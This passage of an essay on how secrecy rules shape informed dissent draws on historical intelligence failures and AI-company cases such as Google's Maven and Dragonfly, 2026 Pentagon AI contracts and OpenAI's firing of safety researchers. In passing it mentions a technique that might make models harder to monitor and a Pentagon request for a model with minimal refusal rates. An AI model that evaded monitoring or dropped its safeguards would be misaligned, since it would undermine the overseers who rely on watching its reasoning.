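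Kennedy needed to encourage more criticism from the people in the room if the trouble was groupthink, but to bring in other people if it was exclusion. Fulbright's objections were largely moral and political, and the planners could answer that they knew the military facts and he didn't. Amory's analysts would have been much harder to dismiss. Of the three cases, this is the one where including the excluded people would have been most likely to change the decision, because Kennedy already had doubts and was looking for reasons to cut the plan back. A different decision is still far from certain, because political pressure and the problem of what to do with 1,400 trained exiles would have remained.

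A secret group can also decide well. In October 1962, after spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy kept the discovery from the public for almost a week while a small circle of advisers debated what to do. Many of them first favored an air strike, but the group moved toward a naval blockade as they argued. This time the circle included the CIA's analysts, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that the others would speak more freely.

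### The swing after September 11

In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001. On September 11 they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, found several occasions when someone with one of these facts was talking to someone who needed it. In June 2001, FBI agents investigating an al-Qaeda attack on an American warship met with a CIA analyst and looked at photographs of the Malaysia meeting. The analyst knew about the visa but thought he wasn't authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Staff who fear breaking a secrecy rule tend to treat it as stricter than it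 is. In August, for example, when the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar, an analyst at its headquarters told one of those agents that he couldn't join the search, because the rules separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. The Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules, which would have let him take part.

The people missing these facts were investigators, not participants in a debate about strategy, so we can learn less about dissent from this case than from the other two. But it is strong evidence that need-to-know rules can fail even when everyone wants the same thing. The Commission thought that with more effort the FBI might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot, but it did not say that sharing information would certainly have prevented the attacks. CIA director George Tenet heard in August that the FBI had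 arrested a suspected extremist who was taking flying lessons, and he didn't connect this with the large attack he had feared all summer.

The Commission objected to need-to-know mainly because the rule assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It recommended a culture of sharing instead, and the government began to share information much more widely. The State Department, for example, put many of its diplomatic cables on a network that hundreds of thousands of military and civilian employees could use.

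One of them was Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In 2010 Manning gave WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. The State Department took its cables off the network, and the military limited the copying of files onto discs and memory sticks. In October 2011 President Barack Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programs against insider threats. Two years later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, still copied a huge collection of its files.

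The government went from withholding a fact from the people most likely to use it to giving entire archives to people with no use for them. The agents on the warship case needed to know one thing about one man's visa. Manning, whose job concerned Iraq, could download cables from embassies all over the world. Manning's case therefore doesn't show that sharing and security simply trade off against each other.

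### What company staff can do that Szilard couldn't

An AI company has much less power over its employees than the Manhattan Project had. The Army drafted some suspected spies and sent them to posts where they could do no harm. The first page of the Franck Report carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorized person was a crime under the Espionage Act. A company can fire people and sue them, but outside classified government work it usually can't threaten them with prison for describing a decision they think is wrong.

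Resigning also puts more pressure on a company than it did on Los Alamos. Los Alamos lost an experienced administrator when Condon left, but his colleagues had nowhere else to build an atomic bomb, and few of them wanted to leave during a war. An AI researcher can join a rival within weeks and take several colleagues along, which gives leaders a reason both to listen to their researchers and to tell each of them less.

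Government agencies, unlike companies, can be examined later by investigators from outside a project who have the power to open its files. Kirkpatrick could question the CIA's planners, and the 9/11 Commission could demand documents from several agencies. The public often waited a long time for the findings, and the CIA did not release Kirkpatrick's report until 1998. A private company has no general duty to let historians into its archives, so if an AI company made a mistake like the Bay of Pigs, the public might never learn that the company's own experts could have warned against it.

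The freedom to resign also doesn't help someone who lacks the facts. Lena could resign tomorrow and speak to any reporter, but she could only say that the testing seemed rushed, whereas Szilard could have told the newspapers a great deal if the law had allowed it.

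## What happened when staff learned late about a project or deal?

In 2018, Google's employees used freedoms that Szilard had lacked. After finding out about two projects that the company had kept from most of them, they petitioned, resigned and talked to reporters, and Google dropped both. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used similar methods against military deals in 2026, with more mixed results.

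### Project Maven

In September 2017, Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, but did not announce the deal. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes emails from that month in which Google staff discussed whether to make it public. Google was working through another contractor, ECS Federal, and the Pentagon would not mention Google without its approval. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist of Google's cloud business, worried about news stories saying that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Aileen Black, from the defense sales team, predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested releasing it "on our terms."

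The emails are mostly about publicity, and Google seems to have had little technology to protect. Google later told Conger and Cameron (*Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*) that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data.

Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that most employees outside Google's cloud business learned about a military contract in February 2018, five months after the company signed it, when questions spread on internal message boards. The press had reported on the contract by March. More than 4,000 people, about 5% of full-time staff, signed a petition against it, and about a dozen resigned. Nine engineers refused to build an air gap that would have helped Google win more sensitive military work. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Google postponed the feature, and another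 said that Google reduced its scope.

Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. According to the leaked emails, Google expected $15 million over 18 months, and the sales team expected the program to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept published the emails on May 31, 2018. The next day, Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. The emails may have had little influence on that decision, since the protests had already gone on for three months.

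A week later Greene wrote to staff that she had not always had accurate information about Maven. She regretted not correcting the $9 million figure sooner, and explained that a correction would have leaked and started another round of press coverage. So Google's employees spent part of the debate arguing from a number their managers knew was wrong.

Secrecy delayed dissent over Maven and then made it angrier. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who resigned from Google in April 2018, cited the lack of clear communication and said managers seemed surprised by how staff reacted once they were told more. If managers had asked staff in the summer of 2017, they could have turned the contract down quietly. They might also have accepted it, since about 95% of employees never signed the petition.

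### Dragonfly

Google kept Dragonfly more secret. The project was a search engine for China that would have blocked terms such as "human rights" and "student protest." Much of what is known about it comes from two 2018 articles in The Intercept, *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* and *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*. Their main named source is Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who worked on the project before leaving Google. The other sources are unnamed employees.

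| Date | What happened | Who knew about the project |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Chief executive Sundar Pichai and a few others start discussing the plan | A handful of executives |
| Early 2017 | Zunger begins the privacy review and warns that Chinese users could face detention for their searches | Also a small group of engineers and six to eight privacy and security reviewers |
| Late June 2017 | Senior leaders meet about Dragonfly without notifying Zunger or the security reviewers | Still a small group |
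| July 2018 | The head of search tells engineers to have it ready for quick deployment | A few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees |
| August 2018 | The Intercept reveals the project, and then the Chinese search data that engineers used to develop it | Everyone |
| By mid-December 2018 | Google cuts off the data and moves several groups of engineers to other work | Everyone |

Zunger had the facts in 2017 and knew that a decision was coming, but he lacked the other two conditions for informed dissent. Managers told some staff that they could lose their jobs for discussing Dragonfly with colleagues outside the project, and discouraged its teams from talking to one another. Staff also weren't allowed to raise it directly with Pichai or Google's founders. One founder, Sergey Brin, later told employees he had known nothing about it. Zunger wrote in his report that Google would find it difficult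 or impossible to resist Chinese government requests for users' data. He had planned to present the report at the June meeting, and doesn't know what became of it.

Zunger blames Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, and says Beaumont wanted the privacy review to be a formality. Three other people who worked on the project supported Zunger's account. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept. Gallagher (2018) reports in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* that Caesar Sengupta, another executive on the project, denied that anyone had sidelined the reviewers.

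In August 2018, Google's privacy team learned from The Intercept that Dragonfly's engineers had been studying what people in China typed into 265.com, a website that Google owned. Google's rules required the team to review any such use of search data, but nobody had told it. Its members confronted the executives in charge, and Google suspended access to the data. Two sources said this effectively ended the project, because the engineers could no longer make the results accurate.

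Reviewers with similar jobs had failed in 2017. By August 2018 they could point to a specific breach of a company rule, which is harder to dismiss than a general warning about human rights. But they were also complaining during a public scandal, while US senators and human rights groups were attacking the project. The same complaint made privately in 2017 might have failed, as Zunger's report had. Earlier knowledge would probably have helped only if the reviewers also had the power to stop the work.

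Silencing employees seems to have been a side effect of avoiding bad press with Maven, but it may have been one of the aims with Dragonfly. A current employee told The Intercept that the leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations," and Zunger thought the restrictions were meant to prevent objections. If so, they prevented them for more than 18 months and then made the reaction worse. By then, some employees no longer believed management. After Google said it had no plans to launch, a group of them searched its code and found what they took to be continuing work, The Intercept (2019) reported. Changes to the code don't prove that anyone still meant to launch.

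### Google's rule on documents

Employees could investigate Dragonfly because Google had long let them open nearly any internal document. Gallagher and Bergen (2019) report in *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* that such searches were integral to the campaigns against both projects. Google began to enforce limits on these searches in 2019.

Google had a policy on "need to know" documents from 2007 and updated it in October 2018. In May 2019 its top lawyer, Kent Walker, reminded all staff by email that opening such a document without permission could get them fired. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*, the documents weren't necessarily labeled, so employees might break the rule without knowing it. Walker then clarified that Google typically fired people only for intentional violations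 that led to leaks, risks to users' privacy or harm to coworkers. One employee said that organizing against Maven would have been much harder under these policies.

Google had ordinary reasons for the change. Walker wrote in November that a company of more than 100,000 people couldn't give everyone the full context on everything. A spokeswoman cited the duty to protect user and customer information, and said Google was not limiting anyone's ability to raise concerns or debate what the company did. Its cloud business also had to convince clients that their data was safe. Some programmers responded with a tool that could send Walker an automatic email whenever they opened a document.

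On November 25, 2019, Google fired four employees for what it called systematic searches for other people's work. One of them, Rebecca Rivers, had opposed Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection. She said she had simply typed "CBP" and "GCP" (Google Cloud Platform) into a portal open to all staff, and had never opened anything labeled "need to know," according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Another, Laurence Berland, admitted looking at colleagues' calendars but said every employee could see them. Google had a stronger case on the calendars, because it said one of the four had subscribed to coworkers' calendars and received emails about their medical appointments and family activities.

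Other employees told Gallagher and Bergen that they were now afraid to click on documents from other teams. Google said this fear was unfounded.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organize, investigated and issued a complaint in December 2020. It alleged that Google had applied the need-to-know rules only to employees engaged in protected organizing, according to Vice's *Here's the NLRB Complaint Alleging Google Illegally Fired and Surveilled Workers*. The NLRB also alleged that Google had illegally fired Berland and Kathryn Spiers. Shortly after dismissing the other four, Google had dismissed Spiers, an engineer, for adding a pop-up message about labor rights to an internal tool. Google called the employees' actions a serious violation of its policies. The case went to trial in August 2021, then stalled over 1,507 documents about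 a consulting firm that Google had hired to advise it on unions.

No judge ever ruled on whether Google had used the document rule to suppress organizing. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that Google settled with six engineers in March 2022 on confidential terms, and that none of the four it fired got their jobs back. The NLRB's docket for the case, *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer* (2019), lists it as closed.

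The settlement also left open whether the law protects this sort of dissent. US labor law protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions. Google's lawyer argued at the trial that this protection doesn't cover protests against the company's choice of customers. If that is correct, an employee who searches internal files for evidence about a military contract may have no protection, even though she would have some if she were looking for evidence about her own pay.

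### OpenAI's five days

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept had to sue to see them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of related documents, many heavily redacted.

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use AI companies' models for "all lawful" purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon gave it until Friday, February 27, to back down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits. Meanwhile, he was negotiating his own deal with the Pentagon, according to Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*.

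OpenAI's staff heard about the company's Pentagon deal a few hours before the public did. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told a company meeting on Friday afternoon that a potential agreement was emerging. He said that OpenAI would control its own safeguards and would run its models only in the cloud, which would keep them off drones and aircraft. He also said that the government was willing to write OpenAI's limits into the contract. He announced the agreement that evening. Employees therefore knew the main terms as OpenAI's negotiators summarized them, but nothing in the reporting suggests that ordinary staff had read the contract.

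On Saturday OpenAI published some of the terms, and outside observers immediately questioned whether they would hold. On Monday Altman announced changes. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, limit the use of commercially purchased data such as phone locations, and bar use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a separate contract change. The added language Altman posted didn't mention autonomous weapons. On Tuesday he told staff that rushing the deal had been a mistake.

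OpenAI's Pentagon deal is the clearest of these cases in which earlier knowledge would probably have helped. People outside the company spotted the weakness in the surveillance terms within a day of seeing them, and OpenAI announced a fix two days later. A few skeptical employees with the text could have found the weakness on Friday morning. But OpenAI was under other pressure too, as customers were switching to Claude and activists had covered the sidewalk outside its offices with chalk messages. Altman said he was trying to de-escalate the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, which also gave him a reason to hurry.

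Employees still couldn't check the new language, and Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, asked for independent lawyers to analyze it. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe the contract contained the exclusion of intelligence agencies. Carson isn't neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but employees without the full text couldn't prove him wrong. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI and the Pentagon have reportedly called that document a draft, and the request doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. But in February Altman had assured staff that the government wouldn't force OpenAI's models to do tasks they refused, and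 employees weighing that assurance would have liked to know what the Pentagon wanted.

### Anthropic's leaked memo

Anthropic's staff knew much more about what their chief executive thought. *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei had always discussed his views openly on Slack and trusted employees to keep them confidential. The negotiation was more private. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes a tense exchange between Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, which became public only when a court released the emails in the summer. Employees knew the two limits Amodei was defending, but it isn't clear whether they saw any draft terms.

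This openness had a downside. On March 4 The Information published a leaked memo in which Amodei criticized OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator. Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but White House officials were trying to calm the dispute. Albergotti's unnamed sources say the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei apologized the next day. The administration might have gone ahead anyway, but the memo can't have helped. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, a figure the department's technology chief confirmed (Constantin, *Top Pentagon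 official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

Curi reported in October that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal after this clash. Her article covers this in one sentence, with no names, dates or demands. The researchers may have objected to particular terms, or their public criticism may have made officials doubt that the company could keep to an agreement. Amodei's emails show that he held to the same two limits throughout, so the researchers may mostly have made it harder for him to compromise on something he already believed.

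### Google's second Pentagon revolt

Some Google employees learned about the company's 2026 deal with the Pentagon before Google signed it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent it. On April 27, hundreds of employees sent Pichai a letter about "ongoing negotiations" with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, and Google signed the deal a few hours after it was sent.

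The Pentagon can now use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose," and Google has no right to veto the Pentagon's operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

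Secrecy limited this protest but didn't prevent it. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the deal or had signed it. Many still didn't know about the deal a week later, and some hadn't heard of the letter. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven petition, although Google had grown a great deal since 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google later shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists through which news of Maven had spread.

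Telling all staff about the deal might not have changed the outcome. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without much risk, but by April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just punished a company for refusing. Layoffs had also made engineers easier to replace. One of the letter's signers told Bloomberg that when staff asked about the deal, managers mostly encouraged them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts.

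An internal ethics review may have achieved more than the letter did. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February, after the review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The article doesn't say what the reviewers concluded, so the review may not be why Google withdrew, but the reviewers did know about the project before Google was committed to it.

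### Why companies keep deals confidential

A company that tells thousands of employees how far it will compromise should expect the other side to find out. Amodei's memo hurt Anthropic even though it didn't reveal the company's bargaining position. Leaks can also help competing bidders. Google beat other large technology companies to Maven, and could have lost it if Amazon had learned Google's price. Some customers also insist on discretion. The Pentagon said in 2018 that it did not name Maven's contractors, although Google's emails show that the Pentagon was leaving the publicity largely up to Google.

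Securities law gives companies another reason to tell few people about a deal large enough to affect the share price. Employees who know about it early and trade on that knowledge are breaking the law, so it is simpler to limit who knows. This reason would apply much more to a major acquisition than to Maven. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017. $15 million is about 0.01% of that, and even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2%.

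All these reasons apply mainly to prices, bargaining positions and timing. Google's employees objected to Maven because of what the military would use it for, and most of them could have argued about that without knowing the price.

### When the government keeps the secret

Companies had at least some power to share every secret described so far. Altman can read any OpenAI employee into a tent or abolish the tent, and an employee who breaks its rules risks being fired. But the government decides who may know classified information, and passing it to someone without clearance can be a crime. These rules bind chief executives as well as engineers. Someone at Lena's company who worked on a classified project might know about a use of the company's model that they couldn't legally mention to their own boss.

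Classification can therefore hide what a model is doing from the company that made it. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the signers of Google's letter feared this because Google would lose the ability to monitor Gemini's use once it was on classified networks. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* reports that Altman told staff at his March meeting that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions." Employees might think one military operation was good and another bad, he said, but "you don't get to weigh in on that." Altman was talking about who has the authority to decide, but under classification a company may also never learn that there was something to weigh in on.

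This, or something close to it, had already happened to Anthropic. During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The US military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, the program that Google had left. The software company Palantir now supplied Maven, which reportedly ran on Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

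Classification may be only part of the explanation. The Pentagon got Claude through Palantir rather than directly from Anthropic, and software companies often don't know what their customers do with a product. But Amodei could press an ordinary customer for an answer and tell his staff what he learned. An Anthropic employee who wanted to argue in June that the company should keep Claude out of targeting needed to know whether it had contributed to the deaths in Minab, and Amodei couldn't tell her.

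## Do secrecy rules silence dissent inside AI companies?

An employee who says nothing about a decision may not know the facts behind it, or may know them and be afraid to raise them. It's hard to tell which from outside. Suppose 1,000 people work at Lena's company, and 80% of those who know about the logging fault would object to the release if they felt safe. Suppose also that fear of punishment would silence 95% of these objectors.

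| Who knows about the fault | Objections if staff feel safe | Objections if staff are afraid |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 employees | 800 | 40 |
| 50 employees | 40 | 2 |

A chief executive who receives 40 objections can't tell from the number whether few people know about the fault and they speak freely, or everyone knows and few dare to speak. Telling the whole staff would bring in 760 more objections in the first case and none in the second. If few people know and few of those dare to speak, the executive receives only 2 objections, and fixing either problem alone raises the number to 40.

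Compartmentalization is designed to keep facts from people. Secrecy rules can also make employees afraid, especially if they aren't sure what the rules cover and can be fired for a mistake. Most of the public evidence about this fear comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, the firings followed an internal power struggle, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive.

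Aschenbrenner blames his firing from OpenAI on a security memo he wrote. According to his account, as summarized by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, a major security incident followed the memo, and he then shared the memo with the board. (Fortune reports that the memo came after the break-in.) In his account, OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board and looked for a reason to fire him. He had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman.

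In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a timeline he thought the company had already made public.

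This is only his account, as thezvi warned at the time, and OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If he is right, OpenAI punished an employee for going to the board, which an informed dissenter should be able to do, but if OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary rule against someone who was also a critic. Much less is public about Izmailov's case, so it adds little evidence either way.

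In May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused anyway. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

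Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises.

An exit agreement applies to people who have left, but it can also affect debate inside the company. An employee who is thinking of resigning in protest will hesitate if that means losing most of her savings or keeping quiet about her reasons. If she leaves and keeps quiet, her colleagues lose the chance to learn why. People who had signed OpenAI's agreement couldn't talk about it, so those still working there had little chance to learn about it before they resigned.

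In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to allow open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

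Four of the signers still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Four is a small number, but their anonymity suggests that even people willing to join a public protest thought it was risky to use their names.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

By September 2026, people at OpenAI were saying alarming things on X under their own names. On September 10, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. The next day, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Three weeks later, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes both posts in its report on the firings.

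Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on the same investigation. He was also trying to get several AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Wang had helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also asked in March for independent lawyers to analyze the Pentagon contract.

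On October 1, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It described "a pattern of misconduct," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

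Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in posts on X and in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), both published the next day, quote the posts. The table combines the posts with the letter.

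| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI told him this in person, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation |
| Mikita Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any. He removed sensitive details before sending documents out, checked with his managers, and coordinated with board members and top executives |
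| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak and colleagues also use the letter to answer rumors. On September 1, The Information reported on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that worried people because it might make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the story hurt their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard that people inside OpenAI were accusing them over a board-level memo. They write that they had no chance to respond because nobody had raised the accusation with them.

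OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo that it said an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on October 7. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, adding that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, make sure its models can still be monitored, and spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

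The two sides therefore agree on most of the policy and disagree about what the three researchers did. Each researcher's account is specific enough for OpenAI to refute if it is false. OpenAI's accounts are vaguer and not obviously consistent. On October 2 The Straits Times reported that the violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. A week later OpenAI didn't link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, in NPR's words. These statements could all be true if contact with an evaluator was one violation among several.

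OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information each researcher mishandled, who received it or which rule this broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company would have good reason to protect that, since an attacker could use it, but people investigating a break-in also need to know how the company's systems fit together. Korbak and OpenAI's security staff may have sincerely disagreed about whether his handling of a detail was part of his job or a breach.

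Some members of Congress sided with the researchers. Representative Greg Casar said on X that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, though a lawyer quoted by Nolan doubted that whistleblower law covered the researchers. On October 31, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

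In November, OpenAI clarified one rule by giving outside assessors its list of approved employees. Researchers on the list no longer have to guess whether they may talk to the assessors. For everyone else, the rule is also clear, but it is stricter than what Korbak and Balesni describe as normal before October.

### Did the firings frighten anyone?

Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. The letter says "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Wang wrote on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next."

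This is fairly weak evidence. The three had lost their jobs a week earlier and had good reason to think badly of OpenAI. They knew how their former colleagues felt only from those who got in touch, and people who were angry about the firings were probably the most likely to do so. The letter doesn't quote any current employee or give the number who had complained.

But OpenAI can't disprove a chilling effect by showing that it had good grounds for the firings, because the effect depends on what the remaining staff believe. They know that the company fired three colleagues and that the three deny doing anything wrong, but they don't know what the violation was. OpenAI may be unable to tell them without revealing the sensitive information again. An employee who doesn't know exactly what a colleague did wrong has to avoid anything that might be similar, including conversations that the company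 would have been happy for her to have.

Money makes this worse. Suppose Lena would lose $2 million in unvested stock if her company fired her. She wants to post a worry about the test results on Slack, but thinks there is a 2% chance that the message would break a rule she doesn't know about and get her fired. Her expected loss from posting is $40,000, so she may well stay quiet even though the message is probably allowed. If her director confirms that the rules permit it, that expected loss disappears and the company gives up no secrets.

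The effect would probably be strongest among people who work with outsiders, because all three of these cases involved either outside groups or somebody else's email. They are less relevant to an employee who only wants to tell her manager that a release looks rushed. Aschenbrenner's case is more relevant to her, if his version is true, because he says he got his warning for telling the board.

### How leaks make leaders less candid

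Secrecy rules exist because employees leak, and leaks also affect what leaders are willing to tell staff. At Google in 2018, Diane Greene put off correcting the $9 million figure for Project Maven. No rule kept the real figure from employees, but she decided that telling thousands of them was the same as publishing it, because the correction would have reached the press.

A version of the earlier leak formula suggests why this gets worse as companies grow. Suppose each reader of a chief executive's memo has a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing it to a reporter. In a company of 150 people, the memo has about a 3% chance of leaking. In a company of 5,000, the chance is 63%, even though each employee is just as trustworthy. A chief executive who sends 5,000 people one frank memo a month should expect seven or eight of the memos to leak each year.

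Meta's leaders responded to leaks by saying less. At a company meeting in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg complained that he tried to be open but everything he said leaked, so he would avoid some subjects. Meta had also changed how it picked questions for these meetings so that it could skip those whose answers would cause trouble if leaked. Reporters soon had recordings of the meeting, and they also obtained a memo warning staff about leaks. In February, Meta told The Verge that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to fire more. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that people who leak to force a change usually make that change less likely.

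In November 2019, Google CEO Sundar Pichai replaced the company's weekly all-staff meetings with monthly ones, partly blaming employees who kept leaking the discussions.

Anthropic tolerated the risk of leaks for longer. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he addressed the whole company every two weeks and also wrote a lot on Slack. He wanted employees to trust him to describe problems honestly, without the defensive language that companies use in public. WIRED had already published one of his Slack messages in July 2025, in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states and admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. The memo attacking OpenAI and Trump leaked about three weeks after the Patel interview and did more damage.

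In the Gulf note, Amodei set out a decision, the argument against it, and his reasons for going ahead anyway, so employees who disagreed could answer those reasons. Staff lose that chance if a chief executive stops writing this way. A statement written with reporters in mind would probably have said that Anthropic was exploring a range of funding options, which would have given employees little to dispute.

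Meta's approach also has some merit, since it's hard to blame a chief executive for becoming more cautious after a leak like the one in March. But most of the harm came from Amodei's remarks about Trump and OpenAI. Employees didn't need those to debate the Pentagon deal, so he could have left out the insults and kept the reasoning. Zuckerberg's problem was harder because he wanted to avoid whole subjects.

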